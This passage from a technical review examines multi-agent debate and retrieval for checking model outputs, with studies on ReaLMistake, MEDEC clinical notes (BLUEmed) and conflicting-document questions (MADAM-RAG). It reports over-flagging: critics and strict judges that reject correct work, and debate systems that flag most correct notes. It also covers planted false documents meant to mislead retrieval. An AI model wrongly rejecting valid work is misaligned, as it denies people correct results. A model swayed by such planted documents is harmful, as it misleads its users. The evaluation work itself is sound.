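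The table also shows why F2 is a poor measure of over-flagging. DeepSeek-R1, working alone, gave the right verdict on 80% of the maths responses, more than any of the debates, yet its F2 is lower than that of a program that flags everything. Across all three tasks, such a program would average an F2 of about 89, roughly the same as human checkers and higher than every model and debate that Chen and colleagues tested on these responses. On F1, the humans averaged 92 and the program would average about 77.

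Over ten runs in which GPT-4o-mini debated Llama 3.1 70B, a model of similar ability, the collaborative protocol scored 2.6 or 2.1 F2 points higher than GPT-4o-mini alone, depending on which model was the judge. Chen and colleagues report only F2 for these runs, but the counts for the maths and answerability tasks can again be recovered for an earlier single run of the same pair, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. In that run, the collaborative debate caught 165 of 174 errors, compared with 153 for GPT-4o-mini alone, but it also flagged 90 of 106 correct responses, compared with 83. Much of the higher score therefore came from flagging more responses.

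The protocol did not help when the partner was weaker. Over ten runs with Mistral Small, a debate judged by GPT-4o-mini scored 79.4, below the 81.0 of GPT-4o-mini alone. It also did not help when both debaters were copies of GPT-4o-mini, where collaborative debate averaged 80.9 and competitive debate 61.2, compared with 82.2 for a single copy. Two copies of a model make similar mistakes, so a debate between them adds little new information.

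Different models could correct some of each other's errors. Chen and colleagues calculated that a perfect judge, which always sided with the correct model when the two disagreed, would remove 18% to 77% of the better model's errors, depending on the pair and the task. This is difficult to achieve because a real judge has to recognize which model is right.

Scores in competitive debate depended heavily on the judge. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama as debaters, the average F2 was 56.4 when GPT-4o-mini judged and 80.2 when Llama did. In the collaborative protocol, the same swap changed the score by only 0.1. Competitive debate also did worse with more rounds. These models are old by current standards, so the effect sizes may differ for newer ones.

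### How correct agents give way

Consensus-seeking debates often lose a correct answer that an agent has already found. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tracked such changes in groups of three agents built from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The groups followed Du and colleagues' procedure, with two rounds of revision and then a majority vote. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three test sets, and the researchers repeated this five times with different random seeds.

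They compared the vote after the debate with a vote on the agents' first answers, which isolates the effect of the discussion. Across ten groups and three test sets, accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons and rose in nine. All ten groups did worse on common-sense questions, while six did better on school arithmetic. The largest drop was in a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents, which fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on exam questions. A group with one agent of each kind rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on the same test set. Many of the other changes were a point or two, which is within the variation between runs.

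Agents changed from a correct answer to an incorrect one more often than the reverse, and these changes lowered accuracy in most groups. The imbalance alone doesn't prove that agents judged arguments badly. If a group starts with 80 correct answers and 20 incorrect ones, and agents abandon 10% of each, it loses eight correct answers and gains at most two.

An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent agreed with it. This could be reasonable, because an agent that disagrees with two others of equal ability is often wrong. But it also means discussion tends to remove correct minority views, which could make the result better than that of a plain vote.

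Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling the agents that they would earn a point for each correct answer and nothing for agreement. This didn't significantly reduce the number of harmful changes, and in many cases increased it. The instruction gave the agents no new way to check their answers.

Laddha and colleagues found the same problem in debates about whether an answer was correct. In one setting, three copies of Qwen3-4B, a small model, gave verdicts with different amounts of randomness and then criticized one another's reasoning for up to five rounds. When the copies disagreed at the start, a correct copy changed its verdict in response to incorrect arguments in 35% to 40% of cases. Overall accuracy fell only from 87.81% to 87.04%, in part because a debate ended as soon as all three copies agreed.

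Mixing different models made the drop larger. The best mixed group at the standard length limit reached 84.52%, compared with 87.81% for its strongest member alone. These agents had the reference answer, so even reliable evidence doesn't help if an agent's peers persuade it to disregard that evidence.

In a checking system, an agent contributes to a false alarm if it rightly passes a statement but then gives in to a mistaken objection, and to a miss if it rightly flags an error but then accepts a mistaken defence. Which happens more often depends partly on the agents' instructions and on what they tend to do when unsure.

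### Reviewers that reject correct work

Asking a reviewer to look for faults can lead it to report faults that aren't there. An early example is CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to point out bugs in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reported that model critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also invented some. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

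Laddha and colleagues measured the effect of a reviewer's role by giving judge models different instructions for the same task. When they prompted Phi-4-mini, a small model, to be strict and let it reason at length, its accuracy fell from 87.61% to 75.70% as it began rejecting correct answers. When they prompted Llama 3.1 8B to be lenient and answer in one word, its accuracy fell from 86.79% to 76.59% because it accepted wrong answers that came with plausible reasoning.

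The assigned role affected stronger judges much less. With one-word verdicts, the accuracy of Phi-4, the larger model, varied by only 0.55 points across six roles. The strict role lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by only 1.4 points when the model could not reason before answering. Longer reasoning gave it more chances to reverse a correct verdict.

Judges can also favor accepting or rejecting answers when they have not been assigned a role. Among the three best judges in this study, about 60% to 65% of mistakes were accepting a wrong answer. On ReaLMistake, GPT-4o-mini leaned toward rejecting correct answers instead. This tendency therefore has to be measured on each task, using examples of both correct and faulty work.

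### A debate that reduced both kinds of mistake

Cheng and colleagues report a case in which debate without retrieved documents caught more errors and rejected fewer correct answers. They collected 195 proposed answers to 58 hard competition problems in combinatorics, number theory and algebra. Each problem had one correct answer, which people had checked by hand, and two or three incorrect ones, so the system had to accept 58 answers and reject 137.

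Averaged over three runs, a single judge, GPT-5.2 with low reasoning effort, accepted 24.7 incorrect answers and rejected 27.7 correct ones. In a debate between five copies of the same model, false acceptances fell to 3.0 and false rejections to 21.0. The share of incorrect answers flagged rose from 82% to 98%, while the share of correct answers flagged fell from 48% to 36%. The number of problems for which the system judged every proposed answer correctly rose from 19.3 to 34.7.

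This result seems to conflict with the failure of identical debaters in the ReaLMistake experiments. One difference is that each copy here checked the answer in a different way. One checked the algebra, one checked whether the theorems applied, and one solved the problem independently. The other two examined boundary cases and tested the result with numerical or symbolic calculations. The copies shared the same training, but their different methods could expose different mistakes.

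The debate ran for up to five rounds, and in each one an agent had to answer an opposing claim and carry out a new, concrete check. The agent could report that evidence supported the answer, that evidence refuted it, or that the reasoning was insufficient but not refuted. Because of the third option, an agent that couldn't follow a proof didn't have to call it wrong.

Mathematics suits debate without retrieval because an agent can test an objection by doing the calculation. If one agent claims that a formula fails for *n* = 1, another can substitute 1 and check. The result is new information, even though no agent has consulted a document. Agents that argue about who held an office in 2018 can only compare what they learned in training.

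The remaining errors were still mostly false rejections. The system accepted an answer only if at least three of the five agents explicitly supported it, so unresolved doubt counted against the answer. Cheng and colleagues attributed the false rejections to solutions that were too hard to check, mistaken mathematical objections from agents, and mixed evidence that fell short of the threshold.

The comparison doesn't separate the effects of discussion, role and computation. The debate used up to 25 model calls per answer, and the single judge used one. Five independent checks followed by a vote, or one judge with a larger reasoning budget, might have achieved part of the gain. The result still shows that a group of agents without retrieved documents can reduce both kinds of mistake when its members can check the work.

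### What sets the direction of the errors

An agent's role affects which objections it raises, its default determines what it does when unsure, and the decision rule determines how many objections the group needs before it reports an error. Suppose five agents examine a correct but difficult proof. Two confirm it, two can't tell, and one mistakenly reports a flaw. The group raises a false alarm if a proof needs three confirmations to pass, but passes the proof if rejection requires three refutations.

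The second rule isn't better in general. If the proof were wrong and the single objection were right, it would let an error through on the same five verdicts. The choice depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A system that screens training data can discard some good examples without much harm, but one that interrupts a doctor with warnings needs to raise fewer false alarms.

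Changing the role, the default or the rule mostly reduces one kind of mistake while increasing the other. To reduce both, the agents need a way to find out which side of a disagreement is right. In mathematics, they can often do this by calculating. But if two agents disagree about whether a clinical note names the right drug for an infection, they can't calculate what the treatment guideline recommends.

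## A direct comparison on clinical notes

BLUEmed (You et al., April 2026) gives debating agents passages from two medical websites. The researchers also tested retrieval without debate and debate without retrieval on the same notes, which makes this the most direct test of whether combining the methods works better than using either alone. The hybrid did much better than either. But they didn't test a model with neither method, and other features of the system may have changed along with retrieval.

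### The notes

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 3,848 clinical texts that are either correct or contain one planted error. For the 597 notes in the BLUEmed test, annotators with medical training turned multiple-choice questions from medical board exams into short patient notes, writing the right answer into some and a wrong answer into others. In one question, a newborn has an injured collarbone, and the right treatment is to pin the baby's sleeve to the shirt. A note in which the doctors operate instead would contain an error.

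Of the 597 notes, 311 contain an error and 286 don't. The errors are 116 wrong diagnoses, 97 wrong next steps in care, 51 wrong treatments, 36 wrong drugs and 11 wrong disease-causing organisms.

You and colleagues describe these errors as terminology substitutions, such as "methotrexate" in place of "metformin". But many of them take more than a lookup to find. One sample note in BLUEmed's prompt describes a woman who felt sick and dizzy after drinking beer. She had recently taken medicine for a genitourinary infection, and the note reports that cultures showed gonorrhoea. The organism is wrong, because her reaction to alcohol suggests she took metronidazole, which treats trichomoniasis. To find the error, a checker has to infer the drug from the reaction, then the organism from the drug.

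Some labels are debatable. In a note about a woman with fatigue and heartburn, the planted error is a stool test for blood, and the reference answer is an endoscopy. Two doctors checked notes for Ben Abacha and colleagues. One found nothing wrong with this note, and the other objected to something else. On the exam-based notes they read, the two doctors gave the right verdict 81.3% and 68.9% of the time.

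### From note to verdict

BLUEmed first has a language model split the note into three to five short search queries, each about one aspect, such as the diagnosis or a drug. For the woman who drank beer, one query might be about reactions to alcohol during treatment, and another might be about the standard drugs for gonorrhoea.

Each query goes to an embedding search, a keyword search and a live search of the two websites. BLUEmed merges the results with weighted rank fusion:

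score(*d*) = 0.5 / (60 + rank<sub>embedding</sub>) + 0.3 / (60 + rank<sub>keyword</sub>) + 0.2 / (60 + rank<sub>live</sub>)

Falling from first to tenth place in the embedding search lowers passage *d*'s score by only 0.0011, while placing fifth in the keyword search adds 0.0046. Appearing in several lists therefore matters more than ranking high in one.

Two agents, called experts, then read the note. One receives five passages from the Mayo Clinic's website and the other receives five from WebMD, so that a gap in one source doesn't mislead both. You et al. acknowledge that both sites are written for consumers and may cover rare diseases poorly.

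Each expert names the wrong term, if it finds one, and proposes a replacement. It also explains the clinical consequences, gives a verdict and states its confidence. If the experts agree, the debate ends. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and writes a reply, using the same passages as before. Experts who both flag the note but name different errors count as disagreeing.

A judge reads the arguments but not the note. It also receives up to ten new passages, five from each website, so it can check the Mayo Clinic expert's claims against WebMD and the WebMD expert's claims against the Mayo Clinic. You et al. hid the note so that the judge would weigh the evidence instead of forming its own view, but this means the judge can't tell when an expert has misquoted the note.

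Finally, a program applies a sequence of rules, most of which can change a verdict of "incorrect" to "correct":

1. If neither expert has supplied both a wrong term and a replacement, the note passes.
2. If both experts flagged the note and both supplied such a pair, the note stays flagged, even if the judge disagreed.
3. Five rules for common false alarms pass the note if, for example, a laboratory result confirms the diagnosis, or the experts describe one term as merely more specific than the other.
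4. If neither expert gave a confidence score, the note passes.

The five false-alarm rules apply only when the program has found no pair of terms. But rule 1 has already passed every such note, so on this description the false-alarm rules can never take effect. The rule about laboratory results would also be risky if it did apply, since the error in the sample note about gonorrhoea is a culture result.

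### What each system flagged

The main comparison uses GPT-4o for every agent. It includes a single agent with Mayo Clinic passages, a single agent with WebMD passages, a debate without retrieval, and the full hybrid. You et al. ran each system with instructions alone and again with a few labelled sample notes added to the prompt.

The published results give precision and recall but not false-alarm rates, which can be calculated from those figures and the number of notes of each kind. Without sample notes, the debate had a recall of 86.82%, or 270 of the 311 notes with errors. Its precision was 54.44%, so it flagged 496 notes. The other 226 were correct notes flagged by mistake, which is 79% of the 286 correct notes.

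| System | Errors caught (of 311) | Correct notes flagged (of 286) | Recall | False-alarm rate | Recall minus false-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No sample notes in the prompt** | | | | | | |
| Retrieval only, Mayo Clinic | 181 | 117 | 58% | 41% | 17 | 58.6% |
| Retrieval only, WebMD | 193 | 134 | 62% | 47% | 15 | 57.8% |
| Debate only | 270 | 226 | 87% | 79% | 8 | 55.3% |
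| Hybrid | 193 | 75 | 62% | 26% | 36 | 67.7% |
| **With sample notes** | | | | | | |
| Retrieval only, Mayo Clinic | 87 | 31 | 28% | 11% | 17 | 57.3% |
| Retrieval only, WebMD | 93 | 27 | 30% | 9% | 20 | 59.0% |
| Debate only | 249 | 201 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 55.9% |
| Hybrid | 199 | 72 | 64% | 25% | 39 | 69.1% |

The clearest comparison is between the hybrid and the WebMD agent without sample notes. Both caught 193 errors, but the hybrid flagged 75 correct notes, compared with 134 for the WebMD agent.

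The debate-only system caught the most errors because it flagged most of the notes. Adding sample notes made the retrieval agents much less likely to flag a note, and they then missed about 70% of the errors. The hybrid's results barely changed.

### A better checker or a more cautious one

Any checker can reduce its false alarms by flagging less. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from recall shows whether the checker can tell faulty notes from correct ones. The difference, known as Youden's J, is zero for a checker that flags everything and, on average, for one that flags at random. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, uses it to score error checking. The small model gpt-oss-20b caught 96% of planted errors when checking results and 82% when checking worksheets, but it also flagged 39% of the correct results and only 5% of the correct worksheets. Its J was therefore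 higher on worksheets (77 points against 57).

By this measure, the sample notes didn't improve the Mayo Clinic agent. Its recall and false-alarm rate both fell by 30 points, so the difference between them stayed at 17 points. The hybrid's difference was 36 points without sample notes and 39 with them, about twice that of either retrieval agent. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance in a test of 597 notes.

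Choosing at random between the Mayo Clinic agent's two prompts could also bring its false-alarm rate to 26%, the same as the hybrid's. The agent would then catch about 43% of the errors, while the hybrid caught 62%.

A simple vote between the two retrieval agents wouldn't explain the result either. If their mistakes were independent and a note was flagged only when both objected, they would catch 36% of the errors and flag 19% of the correct notes. The difference would again be 17 percentage points, so something in the hybrid other than its decision rule added information.

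F1 reflects little of this improvement. A program that flagged all 597 notes would have an F1 of 68.5, slightly above the hybrid's best score of 68.3. Without sample notes, the debate-only system also had a slightly higher F1 than the hybrid (66.9 against 66.7), although it flagged three times as many correct notes.

You and colleagues also report ROC-AUC, the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen faulty note a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Three of the four results for the retrieval agents are exactly 50.00%, the result a system would get by giving every note the same score. But the agents' verdicts alone, treated as scores of 0 and 1, would give about 59%, which is better than chance. The confidence scores were probably missing and replaced with a default value.

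PR-AUC, which summarizes precision across different levels of recall, is also exactly 50.00% for all four retrieval runs. If every note received the same score, PR-AUC would normally be 52.1%, the share of notes that contain an error. These figures therefore can't be used to compare the hybrid with retrieval alone. The hybrid's ROC-AUC was higher than the debate-only system's (70.2% against 59.5% without sample notes), which agrees with the other results.

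### What else may have changed

Unlike the debate-only system, the hybrid gives passages to its experts and evidence to its judge. Its final rules can also cancel a flag, but You et al. don't specify whether the debate-only system kept those rules. They report no ablation of the rules, so it's unclear how much of the fall in false alarms came from retrieval.

It is also unclear which instructions the experts received. In the main text, You and colleagues write that each expert presumes a note is correct unless it finds an obvious and clinically significant error. The prompt in their appendix gives the opposite instruction: "Do not default to CORRECT."

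An instruction like this can change the results dramatically. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested 15 models on the same 597 notes, with a neutral prompt and with one that told the model to prefer "no error" when a note was ambiguous. The models worked alone and without documents. These are the results for three of them when they always chose the most likely next word:

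| Model | Neutral: recall | Neutral: false-alarm rate | Cautious: recall | Cautious: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% | 61% | 26% | 13% |
| MedGemma 27B | 84% | 65% | 19% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 86% | 73% | 52% | 35% |

A cautious prompt could therefore have produced the whole drop in false alarms from 79% to 26%. But for Llama and MedGemma, the cautious prompt reduced recall more than it reduced false alarms, so the difference between the two rates shrank. For Qwen the difference grew, but only from 12 to 17 percentage points. A similar instruction would probably not explain why the hybrid still caught 62% of the errors.

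Most faulty notes in the test have a correct version that differs by one sentence. Zhang and Beheshti also found that when a model flagged both versions, it had quoted the sentence containing the error from the faulty one in 70% of cases on average. So models could often find the sentence that mattered but couldn't tell whether it was wrong. A relevant medical passage might help by supplying the missing information.

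The claim that debaters without documents flag too much has little support in the two works that You and colleagues cite for it. One is a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues of weaker models judging stronger ones, which Chen and colleagues cite as evidence that competitive debate can be informative. The other, cited for the low precision of debate, is a 2009 paper on reciprocal rank fusion. It compares ways of merging search results and doesn't involve debates between language models, so the reference number is probably a mistake.

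The evidence for over-flagging therefore comes mainly from their own debate-only system, and debates without documents don't always over-flag. In Chen and colleagues' test on maths problems, every form of debate produced fewer false alarms than GPT-4o-mini alone.

Agents without retrieved documents have also done well on MEDEC. *MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had two agents judge each note separately. If they disagreed, a third agent read their reasoning and confidence scores and decided. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, accuracy rose from 58.9% for the model alone to 71.3%, slightly above BLUEmed's best result with the same model.

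Discussion accounted for only part of that gain. The third agent decided 11.6% of the notes, so it can't explain all of the 12.4-point increase. When Ma and colleagues used voting instead, accuracy was still 69.3%. The agents' instructions and the division of the task probably explain much of the rest. Ma and colleagues report only accuracy for this step, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

### The same hybrid with other models

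You et al. also ran the full hybrid with five other backbone models. The table gives recall, false-alarm rate and the difference between them, calculated as before. The figures for GPT-5.2 are approximate because its published precision and accuracy are slightly inconsistent.

| Backbone model | No sample notes: recall | False-alarm rate | Difference | With sample notes: recall | False-alarm rate | Difference |
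|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62% | 26% | 36 | 64% | 25% | 39 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63% | 24% | 39 | 83% | 78% | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 35% | 19 | 62% | 41% | 21 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 20% | 22 | 4% | 3% | 1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45% | 34% | 10 | 38% | 33% | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7% | 7% | 1 | 31% | 30% | 1 |

Gemini's results are the strongest evidence that retrieval alone does not prevent over-flagging. Without sample notes, the Gemini hybrid was slightly more accurate than the best GPT-4o version (69.18% against 69.13%). With sample notes, it still had retrieval, two separate sources and the final rules, but it wrongly flagged 78% of the correct notes, about as many as the GPT-4o debate without documents.

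The rules may not have been able to prevent false alarms in this case. The paper's sample note shows the model how to name a wrong term and its replacement. An expert that learns to supply such a pair for every note will always satisfy rule 1, and if both experts do this for a correct note, rule 2 makes the false alarm final.

The rules can also make a formatting failure look like caution. In Zhang and Beheshti's test, Llama 3.2 3B flagged 98.5% of these notes when working alone with the neutral prompt, but only 7% in BLUEmed. You et al. report that small models often failed to produce output in the required format. If the program can't find the two terms in an expert's answer, it doesn't flag the note.

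A newer backbone model doesn't automatically improve a hybrid. GPT-5.2 is much newer than GPT-4o but did considerably worse. You et al. don't explain why, but they limited each reply to 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), which could hurt a model that reasons at length before it answers. The prompts and rules may also have suited GPT-4o better.

### A similar system from 2025

Maiga, Shah and Yilmaz (2025) had already described a system very similar to BLUEmed in *Error Detection in Medical Note through Multi Agent Debate*. The BLUEmed paper doesn't cite it, and you and your colleagues write that no existing framework combined retrieval and debate in the way BLUEmed does. Their system also has a Mayo Clinic expert, a WebMD expert and a judge that reads the experts' arguments but not the note. The experts fetch web pages directly, and the system cuts each page to 2,000 characters. The judge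 receives no passages of its own, and its verdict is final.

Maiga and colleagues tested this system and several others on 500 exam-based MEDEC notes, using GPT-4o throughout. Because the set was balanced, recall minus the false-alarm rate equals twice the accuracy minus 100, in percentage points.

| System | Accuracy | Recall minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 66.0% | 32 |
| GPT-4o with sample notes and step-by-step reasoning | 69.7% | 39 |
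| The same with WebMD | 70.2% | 40 |
| The same with Mayo Clinic | 72.6% | 45 |
| AutoGen, a discussion between four agents | 74.6% | 49 |
| Hybrid | 78.8% | 58 |

This result supports the hybrid without relying on BLUEmed's final rules. Retrieval added at most three points to a well-prompted single model, and debate between agents using the two sources added another six. The evidence for adding retrieval to a debate is weaker, because Maiga and colleagues didn't test the same debate without web pages. The hybrid's lead over AutoGen also wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.16).

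The two hybrids used the same model and the same websites, yet their best accuracies differ by almost ten points. Different samples of notes could explain part of this gap, but the prompts and the search method also differed. The gap suggests that such details matter about as much as whether a system uses retrieval, debate or both.

### One model with neither method

BLUEmed's partial systems scored lower than GPT-4o alone did in other studies. Ben Abacha and colleagues measured an accuracy of 65.8% for GPT-4o on MEDEC's full test set of 925 notes, and Maiga and colleagues measured 66.0% on their sample. In BLUEmed, GPT-4o reached 57% to 59% with retrieval and 55% to 56% with debate. If GPT-4o alone would also score about 66% on BLUEmed's 597 notes, then retrieval and debate each lowered its accuracy when used separately. The hybrid would then be two or three points better than GPT-4o alone,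 although it beat the partial systems by ten or more.

Other single models had similar results to the hybrid. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, was right on 67.5% of the 597 notes. Its published scores on the full test set imply that it caught about 63% of the errors and flagged about 22% of the correct notes. On the same set, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, caught about 95% of the errors but flagged about 62% of the correct notes. Ben Abacha and colleagues concluded that it often reported errors that didn't exist.

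GPT-5 mini, a small model from August 2025, matched the hybrid more closely. Zhang and Beheshti ran it on the 597 notes with both of their prompts. Its recall and the share of correct notes it passed averaged 69%, which implies that its recall was 38 percentage points higher than its false-alarm rate. The GPT-4o hybrid's gap was 36 or 39 points.

The strongest single-model result on these notes comes from Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*. They tested models with the standard MEDEC prompt, then used a program called GEPA to improve the prompt for some of them. GEPA runs a prompt on training notes and shows another model the mistakes with the right answers. That model rewrites the prompt, and GEPA keeps the versions that do well on separate validation notes. Once the prompt is final, the system makes only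 one model call per note.

| Model, working alone | Accuracy, standard prompt | Accuracy, optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.0% | 81.6% |
| Grok 4 | 69.4% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | not tested |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.2% | 64.2% |

With the standard prompt, GPT-5 alone beat every version of BLUEmed, including the one that used the later GPT-5.2. With the optimized prompt, GPT-5 did about as well as the better of the two doctors. GPT-5 has since had several successors, so current models may score higher.

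The optimized prompts improved accuracy largely by reducing false alarms. With the standard prompt, Qwen3 32B flagged 76.2% of the correct notes. Myles and colleagues attribute this to the prompt's lack of guidance on when a doubtful choice counts as an error. The prompt that GEPA generated for GPT-5 includes an instruction not to replace one acceptable option with another, as well as medical facts such as the usual cause of an infection in the right side of the heart. So the prompt already contained some of the knowledge that BLUEmed looks up for each note.

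These results show that BLUEmed's advantage over its own partial systems is weak evidence that it would outperform a well-prompted model. Retrieval and debate could still be useful for newer models, but none of these studies tested GPT-5 with and without them in the same setup.

### From the test set to a hospital

About half of the test notes contain an error, so every system's precision is higher on the test than it would be in practice. This table applies the recall and false-alarm rates from the runs with sample notes to a hypothetical hospital that checks 10,000 notes, of which 200 (2%) contain an error.

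| System | Errors caught (of 200) | Correct notes flagged (of 9,800) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 160 | 6,890 | 2.3% |
| Hybrid | 128 | 2,470 | 4.9% |
| Retrieval only, Mayo Clinic | 56 | 1,060 | 5.0% |
| Retrieval only, WebMD | 60 | 930 | 6.1% |

The hybrid's flags are right about twice as often as the debate-only system's, but 95% of them are still false alarms. The retrieval agents have slightly higher precision because they flag so little, but they find fewer than half as many errors as the hybrid.

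You et al. estimate that checking a note with GPT-4o costs $0.04, so checking 10,000 notes would cost about $400. Staff time would cost more, because someone would have to review about 20 flagged notes to find each real error.

The share of faulty notes is uncertain and could be higher. Ben Abacha and colleagues cite a survey in which one in five patients who had read a clinical note reported a mistake of any kind. If 20% of notes contained errors that the hybrid could recognize, about 39% of its flags would be right, compared with 22% for debate alone.

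Both calculations assume that the systems would do as well on hospital notes as on exam cases. Myles and colleagues found that GPT-5's accuracy with the standard prompt fell from 72.0% on the exam-based notes to 57.6% on MEDEC's other test notes, which come from real hospitals and also contain planted errors. The BLUEmed study used only the exam-based notes.

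## Giving each debater a different document

BLUEmed divides its sources between two experts, while MADAM-RAG gives every retrieved document its own agent. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced MADAM-RAG for questions on which the retrieved documents disagree, along with RAMDocs, a test set of such questions.

### Why documents disagree

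Their example is the question "In which year was Michael Jordan born?", with four documents:

1. A biography of the basketball player, born in 1963, who played professionally between 1984 and 2003.
2. A profile of a machine-learning researcher with the same name, born in 1956.
3. An altered biography of the basketball player, with 1998 as his birth year.
4. An account of the player's college career and his move to the Chicago Bulls in 1984, with no birth year.

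Documents 1 and 2 disagree because the question is ambiguous, so a good answer gives both years and says which man each belongs to. Document 3 is false, so the answer should leave out 1998. Document 4 is retrieval noise. A system that always picks one answer will omit one of the two men, and one that lists every year it finds will include 1998.

Documents can disagree for other reasons too. Cattan and colleagues wrote a prompt for classifying conflicts, which *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reprints. One of its categories is outdated information, as in the Peru example, where the answer should follow the newest document. *ConflictRAG* (2026), which handles each type of conflict differently, also has a category for differences of opinion, where it presents every view with its source. Knowing the type of conflict seems to help a lot. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026)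 cites a finding by Cattan and colleagues that telling models the type raised their accuracy by about 24 points.

Such conflicts also occur in ordinary web pages. For *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) collected 1,814 real questions with about ten web paragraphs each. For 57.2% of the questions, the paragraphs contained explicit contradictions. The share may be lower in everyday searches because they built the collection to study contradictions.

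### How RAMDocs creates a conflict

RAMDocs has 500 questions, which Wang and colleagues took from AmbigDocs, a set of questions about people and things that share a name. For each question, they kept one to three valid answers and used a web search to find one to three supporting passages for each. They then added up to two false documents and up to two irrelevant or low-quality ones. They made each false document by replacing the correct answer in a retrieved passage with a plausible wrong one.

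The average question has 2.20 valid answers and 5.53 documents. Of these documents, 3.84 support a valid answer, 0.61 support a false one and 1.08 are noise. A response gets credit only if it includes every valid answer and no answer that comes only from a false document, so one with two of three valid answers scores zero.

Wang and colleagues also tested on 1,000 questions from AmbigDocs itself and 1,000 from FaithEval, whose documents contradict each other although only one answer is correct. According to *Thomson* (2026), which also uses FaithEval, a model is supposed to report the contradiction instead of choosing an answer. Wang and colleagues changed this criterion to require the correct answer without the false one, so their scores aren't comparable with FaithEval scores elsewhere.

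### From four documents to one answer

MADAM-RAG works in rounds:

1. Each agent reads the question *q* and its own document *d*<sub>*i*</sub>, then gives an answer and an explanation. For the Jordan documents, the four answers are 1963, 1956, 1998 and "unknown".
2. An aggregator, which is another call to a language model, reads these responses but not the documents. It writes a combined answer *y* and an explanation *e*. Here it should accept 1963 and 1956 as the birth years of two different men and reject 1998.
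3. Each agent reads its document again, together with the aggregator's answer and explanation, and keeps or revises its own response.
4. The debate stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds. The aggregator's last answer is the final one.

The response of agent *i* in round *t* is therefore

*r*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>(*t*)</sup> = *L*<sub>*i*</sub>(*q*, *d*<sub>*i*</sub>, *y*<sup>(*t*−1)</sup>, *e*<sup>(*t*−1)</sup>)

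where *L*<sub>*i*</sub> is the model playing that agent. With an average RAMDocs question, three full rounds take about 20 model calls, compared with one call when all the documents go into a single prompt.

The published code differs from this description. Korn found that it shows agents one another's raw responses between rounds, not the aggregator's summary.

The Jordan example illustrates the design but isn't evidence that it works. The example and its solution appear in the prompts for both the aggregator and the single-call system that Wang and colleagues used for comparison. The solution also leaves out the best argument against 1998, which is that a man born that year couldn't have joined the Bulls in 1984. It treats document 1 as correct and document 4, which has the 1984 date, as not useful.

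### What separate reading protects

If a search returns three passages about the basketball player and one about the researcher, a model that reads all four together may answer only for the basketball player and ignore the other passage. An agent that reads only the researcher's profile doesn't see the competing passages, so its answer of 1956 reaches the aggregator no matter how many passages support 1963.

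Wang and colleagues tested this with 200 questions that had two valid answers and no false or irrelevant documents. One answer always had a single supporting passage, while the other had one, two or three. As the imbalance grew, accuracy fell by up to 8% for Llama 3.3 70B with all the documents in one prompt, and changed less for MADAM-RAG. The majority could still influence the aggregator, which receives three responses for 1963 and only one for 1956.

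Reading documents separately can help even without debate. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *To Isolate or to Score?*, had small models answer from each of several randomly chosen documents separately, then took the most common answer. On questions with contradictory documents, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 13.9% to 50.6%. A version that needed more computation, in which three agents first scored the documents, reached 50.2%.

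The result depends on the model. For Mistral 7B, reading the documents separately raised accuracy only from 18.1% to 24.5%, while adding scoring raised it to 43.5%. Qwen3 8B answered 60.8% of the questions correctly with all the documents in one prompt, but 58.6% with separate reading and scoring. Lee and colleagues also tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, and again those that handled the combined documents well gained nothing from reading them separately. Their questions each had one right answer. On a question with more than one, like the one about Michael Jordan, a vote would discard the answer about the researcher.

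Separate reading also has a drawback, because if an agent misses the answer in its document, no other agent can find it there. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) ran into this problem in *X-MADAM-RAG* with a system that extracts one candidate answer from each document. A program then groups matching candidates, and the system gives one answer, lists the conflicting answers or declines to answer. They tested it with Qwen2.5 7B on Chinese and English passages derived from RAMDocs.

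The system scored 96.7%, against 89.0% for the better of two single-prompt systems. But the passages contained phrases such as "the answer is", and a simple pattern-matching program scored 100%. When Kang and colleagues removed these phrases from a sample of 100 questions, their system fell to 30%, while the single-prompt systems scored 65% and 68%. The rest of the system still scored 100% when given the correct candidate for each document, so the failure occurred in the step that reads each document separately.

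### The gain over a single prompt

The main comparison uses three models from 2024. One of the alternatives, Astute RAG, prompts the model to write passages from memory, sorts these and the retrieved ones into groups of passages that agree, and answers from the group it rates most reliable.

| Model | Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No documents | 26.7% | 4.3% | 5.8% |
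| | All documents in one prompt | 27.3% | 54.2% | 32.6% |
| | Astute RAG | 37.1% | 46.8% | 31.8% |
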